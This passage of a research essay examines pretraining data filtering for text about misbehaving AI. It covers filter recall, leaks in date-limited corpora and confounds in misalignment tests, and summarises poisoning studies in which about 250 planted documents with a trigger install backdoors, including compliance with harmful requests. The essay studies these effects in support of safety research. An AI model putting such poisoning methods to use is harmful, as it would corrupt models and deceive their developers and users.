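The obvious method is to read a random sample of the retained text. Suppose researchers read 10,000 retained documents and find no target text. By the same shortcut, they can be 95 percent confident that survivors make up at most 0.03 percent of the retained corpus. In the assumed case, that still allows for up to 136,000 survivors, more than a quarter of all the target documents. At a rate of 1 survivor per 70,000 retained documents, researchers would need to sample 700,000 documents to find about ten survivors.

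People can't read that many documents, so a second judge, such as a language model, would have to read them first. The judge should work independently of the filter, because one that relies on the same words will miss the same documents. The judge will also flag some harmless documents. If it flags 1 in 1,000 of them, people would have to read about 700 false alarms along with the ten survivors. That is feasible, but the count would still leave out any survivors the judge missed.

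Measuring recall on the full corpus before filtering is more efficient. Researchers would draw documents at random, have the judge pick out likely target text, confirm it by hand, and see how much of it the filter flags. If 0.1 percent of documents are target text, they would need about 230,000 documents to find 230 fresh examples. If documents average about 1,200 tokens, the judge would process about 280 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 500 billion used in pretraining. A team that can afford to train the models could therefore probably afford a proper version of the 230-document test.

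Researchers can find target documents that survived the filter faster by sampling more heavily from near misses, such as documents with one listed term or a score just below the threshold. But an allegory may score far below the threshold, so they still need a random sample of the remaining documents.

The overlap between two filters gives another estimate of how much target text survives. Ecologists count fish this way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in the next catch have marks. Suppose filter A catches 8,000 confirmed target documents and filter B catches 6,000, including 5,000 that A also caught. A caught five sixths of B's documents. If it catches the same share of all target documents, there are 9,600 in total. The two filters together caught 9,000, so about 600 survived both.

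This calculation assumes that A is just as likely to catch a document that B missed as one that B caught. But some documents are hard for both filters to catch. Two blocklists would both tend to miss an allegory, for example, so the true number of survivors is probably higher than 600. The estimate is more reliable when the filters work differently.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets the miss rate in advance instead of measuring it. It mixes short stories in English and Spanish, treats the Spanish ones as the target text, and leaves a set share of them among the unlabelled stories. This is a good way to study how missed text affects a model, but it can't show how much a real filter would miss.

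### Leaks in corpora cut by date

Researchers can also question the trained model about things it could only have learned from documents the filter missed. This has revealed later text in the training data of "vintage" language models, whose developers try to train them only on text from before a certain date. Later text gets in even though a date is much easier to define than a disposition.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus meant to contain no text from after 1930. Yet the model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The team had used a classifier to remove documents with signs of later text, but it missed some. They write that such leaks can come from modern documents with the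 wrong date in their records, or from introductions and footnotes that editors later added to old books.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two leaks to their likely sources. Their model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue they used sometimes dated a serial publication by the year it began. A series on American mineral resources that started in 1882 therefore brought in a passage about the founding of Czechoslovakia, and the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789, brought in text about the civil rights movement.

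They then asked several vintage models about events from after their cutoffs. No model showed knowledge of more than 0.9 percent of the events, or more than 0.1 percent when it also had to give the correct year. But the models also knew little about events from before their cutoffs. The best version of the 1913 model met the stricter standard for only 6.2 percent of those. A model that recalls so little of what it was supposed to learn may also fail to reveal later documents that it trained on, so the low scores may understate the leakage.

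Luo and colleagues add that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked facts, because researchers would have to draw out specific answers and judge them. The same problem applies to dispositions. If a model with a 1913 cutoff knows about the Civil Rights Act, later text almost certainly got into its corpus. But a model that deceives its developers after training without text about AI may have learned this from a document the filter missed, or from the many stories about people who lie.

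## How few surviving documents can instil a behaviour?

In one well-tested case, about 250 documents were enough to teach a language model a behaviour tied to a rare trigger phrase, however much other text it trained on. A general tendency to act well or badly seems to need far more text. If it needed as few documents, a filter that missed a few hundred of them might achieve nothing.

The finding comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into a model's training data. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Early studies measured the planted documents as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. In a corpus of 260 billion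 tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, so large models looked hard to poison.

### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead held the number of planted documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. The team trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

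The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured it by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 or 500, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's standard corpus, and 0.00016 percent for the largest model. The behaviour was about as strong in the largest model, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller. The models also acquired it at similar points in training, when they had seen similar numbers of planted documents but very different amounts of ordinary text.

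### What changes the number

The team also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, it resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. It varied the share of planted documents in the new training data from 0.1 to 5 percent. Again, success depended on how many planted documents the model had seen, and their share of the data made little difference.

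The model needed more planted documents when they were packed densely into a few batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on a behaviour to learn it, so a document adds less when it shares a batch with many others like it. Documents that a filter misses are usually scattered through the corpus, and this arrangement would give each one the most effect.

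To test whether order matters, the team added the planted documents about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through and near the end. With the learning rate held constant, the model learned the behaviour after four batches of only planted documents at each point, so the amount of clean text it had already seen made no clear difference. But four batches hold about 4,000 documents, so the figure of 250 doesn't hold in every case. The number needed can depend on the behaviour and on how the planted documents are arranged, even if it doesn't depend on the size of the corpus.

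Later training on clean text weakened the behaviour. In Pythia, it faded slowly over further pretraining. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. When all the planted examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards removed the behaviour almost completely. In similar experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger chat model, cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of planted examples needed from 20 to 90.

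The number of planted examples needed is "near-constant" because it grew slightly with dataset size in the fine-tuning experiments. The formula the team fitted to its Llama results implies that a dataset a hundred times larger needs only three or four more. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be extrapolated far.

These experiments mostly measured the behaviour before any safety training. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the language switch almost disappeared. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. A few hundred surviving documents could therefore affect a base model without affecting the finished assistant.

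### How a fixed count changes the meaning of recall

If the effect of the target text depends on its share of the corpus, a filter with 99.9 percent recall is excellent at any scale, because it cuts that share about a thousandfold. If the effect depends on a fixed count, the same filter may be good enough for a small corpus and useless for a large one. Suppose a corpus contains T target documents and the model can train on up to N of them without acquiring the behaviour. The filter's recall then has to be at least

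1 − N/T

which gets closer to 100 percent as the corpus grows. The table takes N to be 100, the number that failed in the gibberish experiment.

| Target documents in the corpus | Survivors at 99.9 percent recall | Recall needed to leave at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 percent |
| 500,000 | 500 | 99.98 percent |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.998 percent |

No published filter for text about misbehaving AI has been shown to reach a recall near the last two figures. A developer who needed such a filter would probably do better with a training method that limits what a model learns from the documents that filtering misses.

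A fixed count would also make filtering ablations harder to interpret. Suppose 250 target documents produce the full effect and additional ones add nothing. A model trained on the 500 target documents that survived filtering would then behave just like one trained on all 500,000. Researchers would see no difference and might conclude that the target text had no influence, even though it caused the behaviour in both models.

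Results from small experiments would not carry over to large ones either. A filter with 99.5 percent recall misses 50 of 10,000 target documents, too few to instil the gibberish behaviour. In a corpus 50 times larger, it misses 2,500, which is more than enough. A developer could test the filter on a small model, see the behaviour disappear, and then train a large model that has it.

### Why a disposition may need more documents

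What follows a rare trigger is unusually easy to learn, because the trigger appears only in the planted documents and they all show the same response to it. Adding a billion ordinary documents doesn't change that evidence. AI assistants facing shutdown are a much more common subject. A corpus may contain thousands of texts in which such an assistant resists, complies or has no view, as well as a great many stories about how people behave under threat.

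A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a situation appears in *a* documents where the character misbehaves and *b* documents where it does not. A model that has learned to predict this text well should expect misbehaviour with a probability of about

a / (a + b)

For the trigger, *b* is zero, so the probability is close to 1 once the model has seen enough examples to learn the pattern. With 250 stories of treacherous machines among 100,000 about well-behaved ones, the probability is about 0.25 percent. If the corpus grows tenfold but the number of treacherous-machine stories stays at 250, it falls to about 0.025 percent.

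On this account, the effect of the surviving documents depends on their share of the remaining text about the same situation, which recall doesn't measure. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents about misbehaving AI and 90,000 other documents about AI. A blocklist that catches 98 percent of both leaves 200 and 1,800, so misbehaviour still accounts for a tenth of the documents about AI. Tice and colleagues also used a blocklist that caught both kinds of document, yet their Filtered model had a much lower misalignment rate than their Unfiltered one. Perhaps a model trained on so little text about AI relies more on what it has learned about other characters, in which case the ratio alone can't predict its behaviour.

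The same result is also evidence against the idea that a small, fixed number of documents is enough to instil a disposition. The blocklist probably missed more than 250 target documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions. If 250 were enough to produce the full effect, the two models should have behaved alike. The argument fails if chance or something other than the target text caused the gap between them.

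Other effects of training text do weaken as a corpus grows. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, includes models trained on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same passages inserted. The models trained on the larger corpus memorised those passages less. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the harm corrupted training text does to a model's predictions of clean text grows approximately as a power of the corrupted share.

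Halder and colleagues also explain why a simple theory predicts damage proportional to ε², where ε is the share of corrupted text. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, a small share moves the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε. A model trained on clean text is already at the point where its error on such text is lowest, so a small movement raises that error in proportion to the square of the distance moved. The exponent Halder and colleagues measured was not a whole number, so real training breaks at least one of the theory's assumptions.

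The same reasoning gives a different prediction for a misalignment rate. Clean training doesn't minimise that rate, so a small movement of the weights should change it in proportion to ε. A filter with 99.9 percent recall would then remove about 99.9 percent of the effect. Many people expect this of a good filter, but the prediction assumes that the rate responds smoothly, and the backdoor experiments show that some behaviours have thresholds.

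### When contrary text strengthens a behaviour

Contrary text doesn't always weaken what a model learns from a few documents. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small chat models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the reply gave a bird name that fell out of use after the 19th century. Earlier research had found that such names can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona, answering unrelated questions as if it lived then. With these examples alone, the persona appeared in at most 10 percent of answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the persona appeared in 72 percent of one model's answers to Michael and 77 percent of the other's, but stayed rare in answers to other users.

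The proposed explanation is that the original examples don't show whether the old-fashioned answers go with Michael or with questions about birds. The added examples rule out questions about birds, so the model links the persona to Michael. This contrary text made the behaviour conditional instead of removing it.

The number of examples still mattered. With the same total amount of training but only 100 old bird names, the persona appeared in 7.7 percent of one model's answers. This looks like the threshold in the backdoor experiments, although the team fine-tuned finished models rather than pretraining them.

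Surviving documents could work in the same way if they share a feature the rest of the corpus lacks. If most of the survivors are fables, a model might learn from them that machines betray their makers in fables, and learn from ordinary text about AI that they don't do so elsewhere. A test written like a technical report would then show no misalignment, but a prompt written like a fable might bring it out. Nobody has tested this with a filtered pretraining corpus.

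### Seven million documents for six points

The most direct evidence on how much text a disposition needs comes from Tice and colleagues, who added documents about misbehaving AI to an ordinary corpus. The model that received these documents throughout training got about 7.4 million of them, or roughly 5.5 billion tokens. That is about 30,000 times the number of documents used to create the gibberish backdoor, but they raised the misalignment rate on the Articles questions by only 6 points.

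The team also added much smaller amounts late in training. One model received about 500 million tokens of these documents during midtraining only. Another received 500 million during continued pretraining, a short stage after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of repeated midtraining text. The table gives misalignment rates in percent. The post-trained models were tested without a system prompt.

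| When the model received the documents | Tokens added | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (Unfiltered) | 0 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |

A tenfold smaller amount of target text, placed late in training, had a much larger effect. That effect also carried over to the Textbook questions and lasted through post-training, while the larger amount's effect did neither. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing when the target text appears in training as well as how much of it there is.

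The model that received the documents throughout training had a rate 16 points lower than the midtraining-only model, even though it had seen everything the other model had, plus 5 billion more tokens of the same kind. Forgetting documents from early in training can't explain the difference, because both models received about the same quantity in midtraining. The documents' share of midtraining text can't explain it either, since it was about 1 percent for both.

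Tice and colleagues found that the rate for the model trained on these documents throughout fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the documents' share of the text had not changed. They have no explanation for the drop. The midtraining-only model started from the checkpoint the team took from *Deep Ignorance*, while the other model had its own pretraining run, so differences between those runs could explain part of the gap.

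Timing made a similar difference for documents about well-behaved AI. The base model's rate on the Articles questions fell to 9.2 percent when these documents were spread throughout training, to 6.0 percent when they were added only in midtraining, and to 0.9 percent when they were added in continued pretraining. After post-training, however, the model that had received them throughout training did best.

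Each document that survives filtering in late-stage data may matter much more than one that survives in the main web corpus. A single recall figure for all the training data would not show this difference. A team could filter 500 billion tokens of web text carefully and still lose most of the benefit by filtering a small midtraining set badly.

None of these models shows what a few hundred documents would do. The base models mostly reached their final misalignment rates early in midtraining, which the team takes as a sign that much less text might have been enough. But the team measured them only every 2,000 steps, and by the first measurement a midtraining-only model had been trained on roughly 80 million tokens of added text, or more than 100,000 documents. Tice and colleagues list whether a fixed quantity of text is enough to influence alignment as a question for future work.

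### Dose-response evidence for beliefs and dispositions

To find out how many documents it takes to instil a disposition, researchers have to vary the amount of target text and measure the effect. A few studies have done something close to this, mostly for beliefs and preferences.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added text to the pretraining data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This text made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the training tokens. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on more text. The added text shifted the models' preferences towards the favoured company without needing a trigger, even though ordinary text about both companies remained in the corpus.

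At a given share of added text, the base models shifted by roughly the same amount at every size, especially at the higher shares. The largest model trained on about 20 times as much added text as the smallest, so it should have shifted more if the amount of added text determined the shift, unless the effect had already reached its maximum. The proportion of added text therefore explains the result better than the amount, although model size changed at the same time. The added text also consisted of the same 40 short passages repeated many times, whereas documents that survive a real filter would be varied. Fine-tuning then removed more of the shift from the larger models, with the smallest keeping about 40 percent and the 709-million-parameter model less than 15 percent.

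Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) come closest to measuring a dose-response curve for a disposition in *Social Priors*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a chat model, on invented documents that describe most users of AI assistants as people who exploit others. These documents made up 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 percent of the training tokens, and web text made up the rest. They trained three models at each level. At 1 percent, the models endorsed this view of users 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent after web text alone. The full set had 12,358 documents, so the 1 percent condition used about 120 of them if the 100 percent condition used each one once.

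The models' actions followed their stated beliefs less closely. In a game where the model has $10 and decides how much to entrust to a stranger, it sent an average of $4.38 at the 1 percent dose and $3.51 at 100 percent. The team also made a second version of the documents that avoided describing how AI assistants behave. At 1 percent, this version produced the same level of belief, but the models sent $5.41. Even if we know how many documents are enough to change a model's stated beliefs about people, we may not be able to predict how it will treat them.

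Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AI. In a simulated fishery, they placed it with four ordinary models, which had kept the fish stock going for a full year on their own. Ten of the 15 groups that included the fine-tuned model failed to last the year. The documents can evidently change behaviour in a task with many steps, not just answers to two-option questions. But the team did not report results for smaller amounts of these documents.

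A few fine-tuning examples can have a large effect, as the 164 changed examples in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues suggest. But those examples showed the desired choice directly and came at the very end of training. Documents that survive the filtering of a pretraining corpus are usually much less direct.

The surviving stories also have different morals, so a few hundred of them would probably be weaker, document for document, than a set written to make the same point. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studied implanting false beliefs by fine-tuning on invented documents, found that consistency between the documents and direct reinforcement of the false claim mattered most, while apparent credibility mattered less. Researchers in this field often use thousands of documents for a single belief. The main experiments in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*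 (2026) used 10,000 per fact, although that number was a choice rather than a measured minimum.

No published study appears to have varied the number of real target documents left in a filtered pretraining corpus and measured a disposition. Researchers could put back 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of them, at two corpus sizes, and train several models at each level. Results from the two corpora should line up when plotted against the number of target documents if the count determines the effect, or against their share of the corpus if the proportion does. The researchers would also have to test the models after post-training, because the ranking of the models in the experiments by Tice and colleagues changed at that stage.

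## What else does a filter remove, and what takes its place?

Putting target documents back into a filtered corpus would show how much the surviving ones matter. But the filtered and unfiltered models would still differ in other ways, because the filter also removes harmless documents and the team has to replace the removed text. These differences can be large. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used removed about 46.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, and probably only a small part of that was about misbehaving AI.

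### Why higher recall costs precision

Some target documents are full of words that rarely appear elsewhere, so a short blocklist catches them while removing few harmless documents. To catch the rest, a team has to add words that many harmless documents also contain. The table shows three invented blocklists for a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are about misbehaving AI.

| Blocklist | Documents flagged | Target documents among them | Recall | Precision |
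|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5,000 | 4,500 | 45 percent | 90 percent |
| Medium | 15,000 | 8,000 | 80 percent | 53 percent |
| Long | 90,000 | 9,800 | 98 percent | 11 percent |

The long list removes 1,800 more target documents than the medium list, but it also removes 73,200 more harmless ones, or about 41 for each additional target document.

The cost is so high because the target text is rare:

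precision = recall × target share / flagged share

The blocklist in the real experiment flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. If text about misbehaving AI made up 0.1 percent of all the pretraining data, precision would be only about 1 percent, even with perfect recall. If it made up 1 percent, precision would be about 11 percent. Nobody has published the true share. Tice and colleagues deliberately prioritized recall over precision, and they write that their approach is probably unsuitable for production models.

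Low precision matters more because a filter removes harmless documents for the features they share with the target text. If it removed them at random, the corpus would still contain plenty of others like them. The documents often share a subject or technical style with the target text, and they may also share a source or period. For example, a forum post about keeping promises might mention an AI company in passing, and a blocklist with that company's name would remove the post. OpenAI began in 2015, so pages that name it date from then or later. Removing them leaves less text from the latest years of the corpus, including text on other subjects.

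### What the AI blocklist removed

According to Tice and colleagues, the flagged text was mainly technical documents, articles and online essays about science, software, biology and ecology, and the military and government. Most of these documents matched because they contained a word for an intelligent entity and a word that suggests trouble. The 128 entity terms and 336 trouble words form 43,008 possible pairs, and most pairs account for few documents, so the most frequent individual triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks".

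Several triggers have other meanings. One of the 20 most frequent was the pair "agents" and "risk", which could match an essay about AI agents or a page about insurance agents. A "transformer" is the neural network design behind most language models, but also a piece of electrical equipment. The matching ignores capital letters, so the company name "Anthropic" also matches mentions of the anthropic principle in cosmology. "MIRI" is an AI safety organisation and also an infrared instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope. Unless the full patterns include exceptions, the blocklist removed pages on all these subjects. It also includes the word "extinction", which may help explain why ecology pages were removed.

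Long documents are also more likely to match, since the two words of a pair can appear anywhere in the text. Suppose every 1,000 words of harmless text have a 2 percent chance of containing an entity term and, independently, a 50 percent chance of containing a trouble word. A 1,000-word article then has a 1 percent chance of matching, and a 10,000-word article has an 18 percent chance. But length can't be the only thing that affected the match rate in the real experiment. The blocklist flagged a smaller share of the midtraining data (7.88 percent) than of the pretraining data, even though long documents made up half of the midtraining data.

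The paper prints a few of the removed documents. One is a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, where an advisory board to the US Department of Defense collected views on the ethical use of AI. Some attendees argued that AI could reduce civilian casualties. Another is an essay that praises AI for helping to diagnose cancer, then lists six types of AI that ethical developers should avoid. It calls badly applied AI "dangerous snake oil", and the words "AI" and "dangerous" are enough to trigger the filter. Neither excerpt shows an AI pursuing its own goals. GPT-5.1 had picked out both documents in a separate analysis, so a typical flagged page may be even further from what the filter was meant to remove.

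The 13.8-point gap between the base models could therefore come from several kinds of text. Stories and essays about misbehaving AI may have caused it, as the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis predicts. Neutral text about AI may also have contributed, since without it the Filtered model had fewer expectations of any kind about AI. Or the cause may be pages about risk and conflict that have nothing to do with AI.

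We can't assume that the removed text about AI was mostly negative. Tice and colleagues found few natural examples of well-behaved AI among the documents they labelled, but the sources they chose favour stories and warnings about dangerous AI. They could narrow down the cause of the filter's effect, without any new labels, by applying their blocklist's rules separately. They would train one new model without the documents that contain a general AI term, and another without those that match only an entity and a trouble word.

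### What filled the gap

Tice and colleagues refilled the pretraining corpus with random repeats, so each retained document appeared about 1.1 times on average. If all documents were the same length, about 10 percent would appear at least twice and about 0.5 percent at least three times.

This much repetition is unlikely to affect a model's general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier research that found diminishing returns only after about four passes through the same data. But the team could have avoided the repetition by running its blocklist on another 51 billion tokens from DCLM, the corpus in question, and using the roughly 46.5 billion that passed. The same paper puts DCLM's size at about 3.8 trillion tokens.

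Even fresh documents would not have been a neutral replacement, because in a corpus of fixed size, less text about AI means more text about everything else. The refill gave about 10 percent more weight to recipes, court reports, stories about people who betray each other, and any target documents that the blocklist had missed. If the misalignment rate falls, the extra text could be part of the reason.

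The midtraining refill may have changed the quality of the data as well. Of the 50 billion tokens in that stage, 46.6 billion were distinct. One passage in the paper describes the replacements as coming from the retained pretraining corpus. If that was also true in midtraining, the Filtered model got ordinary web text in place of some higher-quality text, at a stage when the choice of documents seems to have a large effect.

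Researchers can also replace the removed documents with others on the same subject that have passed a second check. A two-stage filter, like the blocklist and classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used, supplies documents that match the blocklist but pass the classifier. For text about AI, using these as replacements would keep the subject in the corpus and remove mainly the negative portrayals, which is closer to what the hypothesis describes.

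Documents that replace the filtered ones can also affect the model if they cover a related topic. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents about misbehaving AI and 90,000 other documents about AI. If a team replaces the 10,000 with more documents like the other 90,000, it increases the amount of neutral and favourable text by 11 percent. The experiment then measures the combined effect of removing bad examples and adding better ones. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, so the addition might account for most of the result.

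Minder and colleagues skipped the weight updates for flagged documents, so they needed no replacement text. Their filtered model learned from less text than the ordinary one, but that difference is easier to describe than the effect of billions of added tokens.

### Whose text other filters removed

The side effects of blocklists are best documented for offensive language. C4, a large corpus of web pages released around 2020, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which was compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 groups of similar documents. Only 31 percent of the pages were in groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics. The remaining 69 percent weren't all mistakes, because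 the list also targeted hateful language.

The losses also affected some groups of people more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on tweets, to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. They also read a sample of excluded pages that mentioned the words "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage.

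Suppose researchers trained one model on C4 and another on the version without the blocklist, to test whether offensive text makes a model rude. The two training sets would also differ in how much text they contained by Black and Hispanic writers and about gay people, so any difference in rudeness could come from that text or from the offensive text.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted how many mentions of identifiable people each one removed. The word list used for the C4 dataset removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. Part of this gap may be intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation that this list and the other harm filters removed most often among Western women. A quality filter trained to prefer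 pages that Reddit users had recommended removed a larger share of the mentions of Western men (44.6 percent) than of Western women (33.1 percent).

Filters with the same purpose also flagged different text. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that another flagged. The phrase "married to" was one of the most frequent matches for a list of hate-speech terms. Two teams could therefore both report removing toxic text even though they had removed largely different sentences. If their ablations gave different results, the choice of filter might be the reason.

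### The filter behind the unfiltered corpus

The Unfiltered model of Tice and colleagues also trained on filtered web text, from the DCLM dataset. Mohri and colleagues report that DCLM keeps only about 1 percent of the crawl it comes from, and its final step is a quality classifier. Developers train such a classifier to distinguish a small set of reference texts from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it scores highest. For DCLM, the reference texts were explanations from Reddit and answers written largely by GPT-4. The "natural" text about AI in this experiment was therefore selected for its similarity to those sources, so results for it may not hold for everything people have written about AI online.

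Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, explain what these classifiers select. For an ideal classifier, the score of a document x rises with the ratio

p(x in the reference set) / p(x in the crawl)

where p is how common documents like x are in each collection. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a document is typical of the reference set. It may just be of a kind that is very rare in the crawl.

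Researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective versions of a web corpus. Stricter selection generally improved scores on a set of school-level questions. But past a certain point, the models usually got worse at predicting the reference texts, and some did worse than a model trained without the filter. When the researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score, only the high-scoring parts became steadily easier to predict, so in effect the classifier had filtered the reference set too. A later version of the study, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds that training on the selected web pages can work better than training on the reference set, even when that set is large enough for training.

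A classifier trained to separate text about misbehaving AI from ordinary web pages also gives higher scores to types of document that are more common in its target examples than in the corpus. Suppose philosophical essays make up 1 percent of the target examples and 0.01 percent of the corpus, a ratio of 100, while news stories about robots make up 20 percent and 2 percent, a ratio of 10. If the classifier can recognise only the type of document, it will remove a harmless philosophical essay before a news story about a robot that deceived its owner. The model is then trained on less philosophical reasoning as well as less text about misbehaving AI.

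### When poor text is useful

Losing harmless documents can matter even if most of them are badly written. Mohri and colleagues took random samples of Common Crawl, applied five filters to the smallest (about 670 million tokens), and trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted ordinary text better after training on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. At 15 million parameters, models trained on most of the filtered versions remained better than the one trained on the unfiltered sample.

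They also added documents with their words shuffled. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled text than without it, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. In that case, they stopped training before the model had caught up, though they expected it would. They suggest that a larger model can still learn from shuffled text which words tend to appear together.

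These results come from models trained on many passes through the data or with far more computing power than usual for the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving the whole crawl unfiltered would become the best choice at about 10^30 calculations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues trained their models for about one pass through the data. Wrongly removed text could therefore affect a small ablation and a much larger model differently, so a team can't assume that side effects measured at one size apply at others.

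The experiments measured how well models predict text, and a disposition may respond differently. Mohri and colleagues expect harm mainly from text that teaches the wrong continuation, such as repeated statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen. Text about misbehaving AI is similar, because it changes what a model predicts after the words "the AI decided to". A model large enough to be unaffected by junk could still learn from such text.

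### An invented effect without the target text

The long blocklist from the table flags 9,800 target documents and 80,200 harmless ones. Suppose that text about misbehaving AI has no effect on the test, but that 8,000 of the harmless documents are articles about business risk, in which human agents often exceed their instructions and profit from it. Suppose also that models trained on these articles expect an agent to overstep when it has the chance.

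A team trains five models on each of four corpora and replaces all filtered text with text that doesn't affect the test. The average misalignment rates are as follows.

| What the team removes | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 percent |
| All 90,000 flagged documents | 34 percent |
| Only the 9,800 target documents | 42 percent |
| Only the 80,200 harmless documents | 34 percent |

With only the first two results, the team would probably conclude, wrongly, that text about misbehaving AI raises the rate by 8 points. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference, because if single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard deviation of about 1.9. The third result shows that removing the target documents alone changes nothing, and the fourth shows that the harmless documents account for the whole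 effect.

If the third rate were 34 percent and the fourth 42, the team's first conclusion would be right. If both rates were 42 percent, either group of documents would be enough on its own to keep the rate up.

To run this test, the team has to sort the flagged documents into target and harmless ones. That is easier than finding the documents a filter missed, because the flagged documents are already in one place. But if the team mistakenly put the articles about business risk in the target group, the third rate would fall to 34 percent, which would seem to confirm the false conclusion.

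## Does a changed score mean a changed disposition or a changed capability?

Even if a team removed exactly the target documents, it would still have to find out whether the misalignment rate changed because the model's disposition changed or because the model understood the questions less well.

### The guessing formula

Let k be the share of two-option questions that a model answers on their content, and m the share of those questions on which it picks the misaligned option. If the model guesses on the rest, and its guesses are split evenly, its expected misalignment rate is

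score = k × m + (1 − k) × 0.5

Poor understanding can make a model look better or worse behaved than it is. Suppose a model picks the misaligned option on 20 percent of the two-option questions it understands and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 20 percent if it understands all of them, but 35 percent if it understands only half. If it instead picks the misaligned option on 80 percent of the questions it understands, the same loss of understanding lowers its score from 80 to 65 percent.

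In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the base model's rate on the Articles questions was 44.7 percent without filtering and 30.9 percent with it. More guessing would have pushed the rate up towards 50 percent, so it can't by itself explain the fall. If both models answered 80 percent of the questions on their content and guessed on the rest, the rate on the questions they understood was about 26 percent for the Filtered model ((0.309 − 0.1) / 0.8) and about 43 percent for the Unfiltered model. The gap would then be 17 points rather than 14, so guessing would have made the effect look smaller.

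Guessing could still explain the gap if the Unfiltered model guessed much more often than the Filtered model. The Unfiltered model scored 5.3 points below 50 percent and the Filtered model 19.1 points below. If both had the same m, the Filtered model must have answered 3.6 times as many questions on their content. Even if the Filtered model understood every question, the Unfiltered model would have understood only 28 percent. That seems unlikely, because the Unfiltered model had been trained on far more text about AI. It did favour options for their position more than any other model, but not enough to account for so much guessing.

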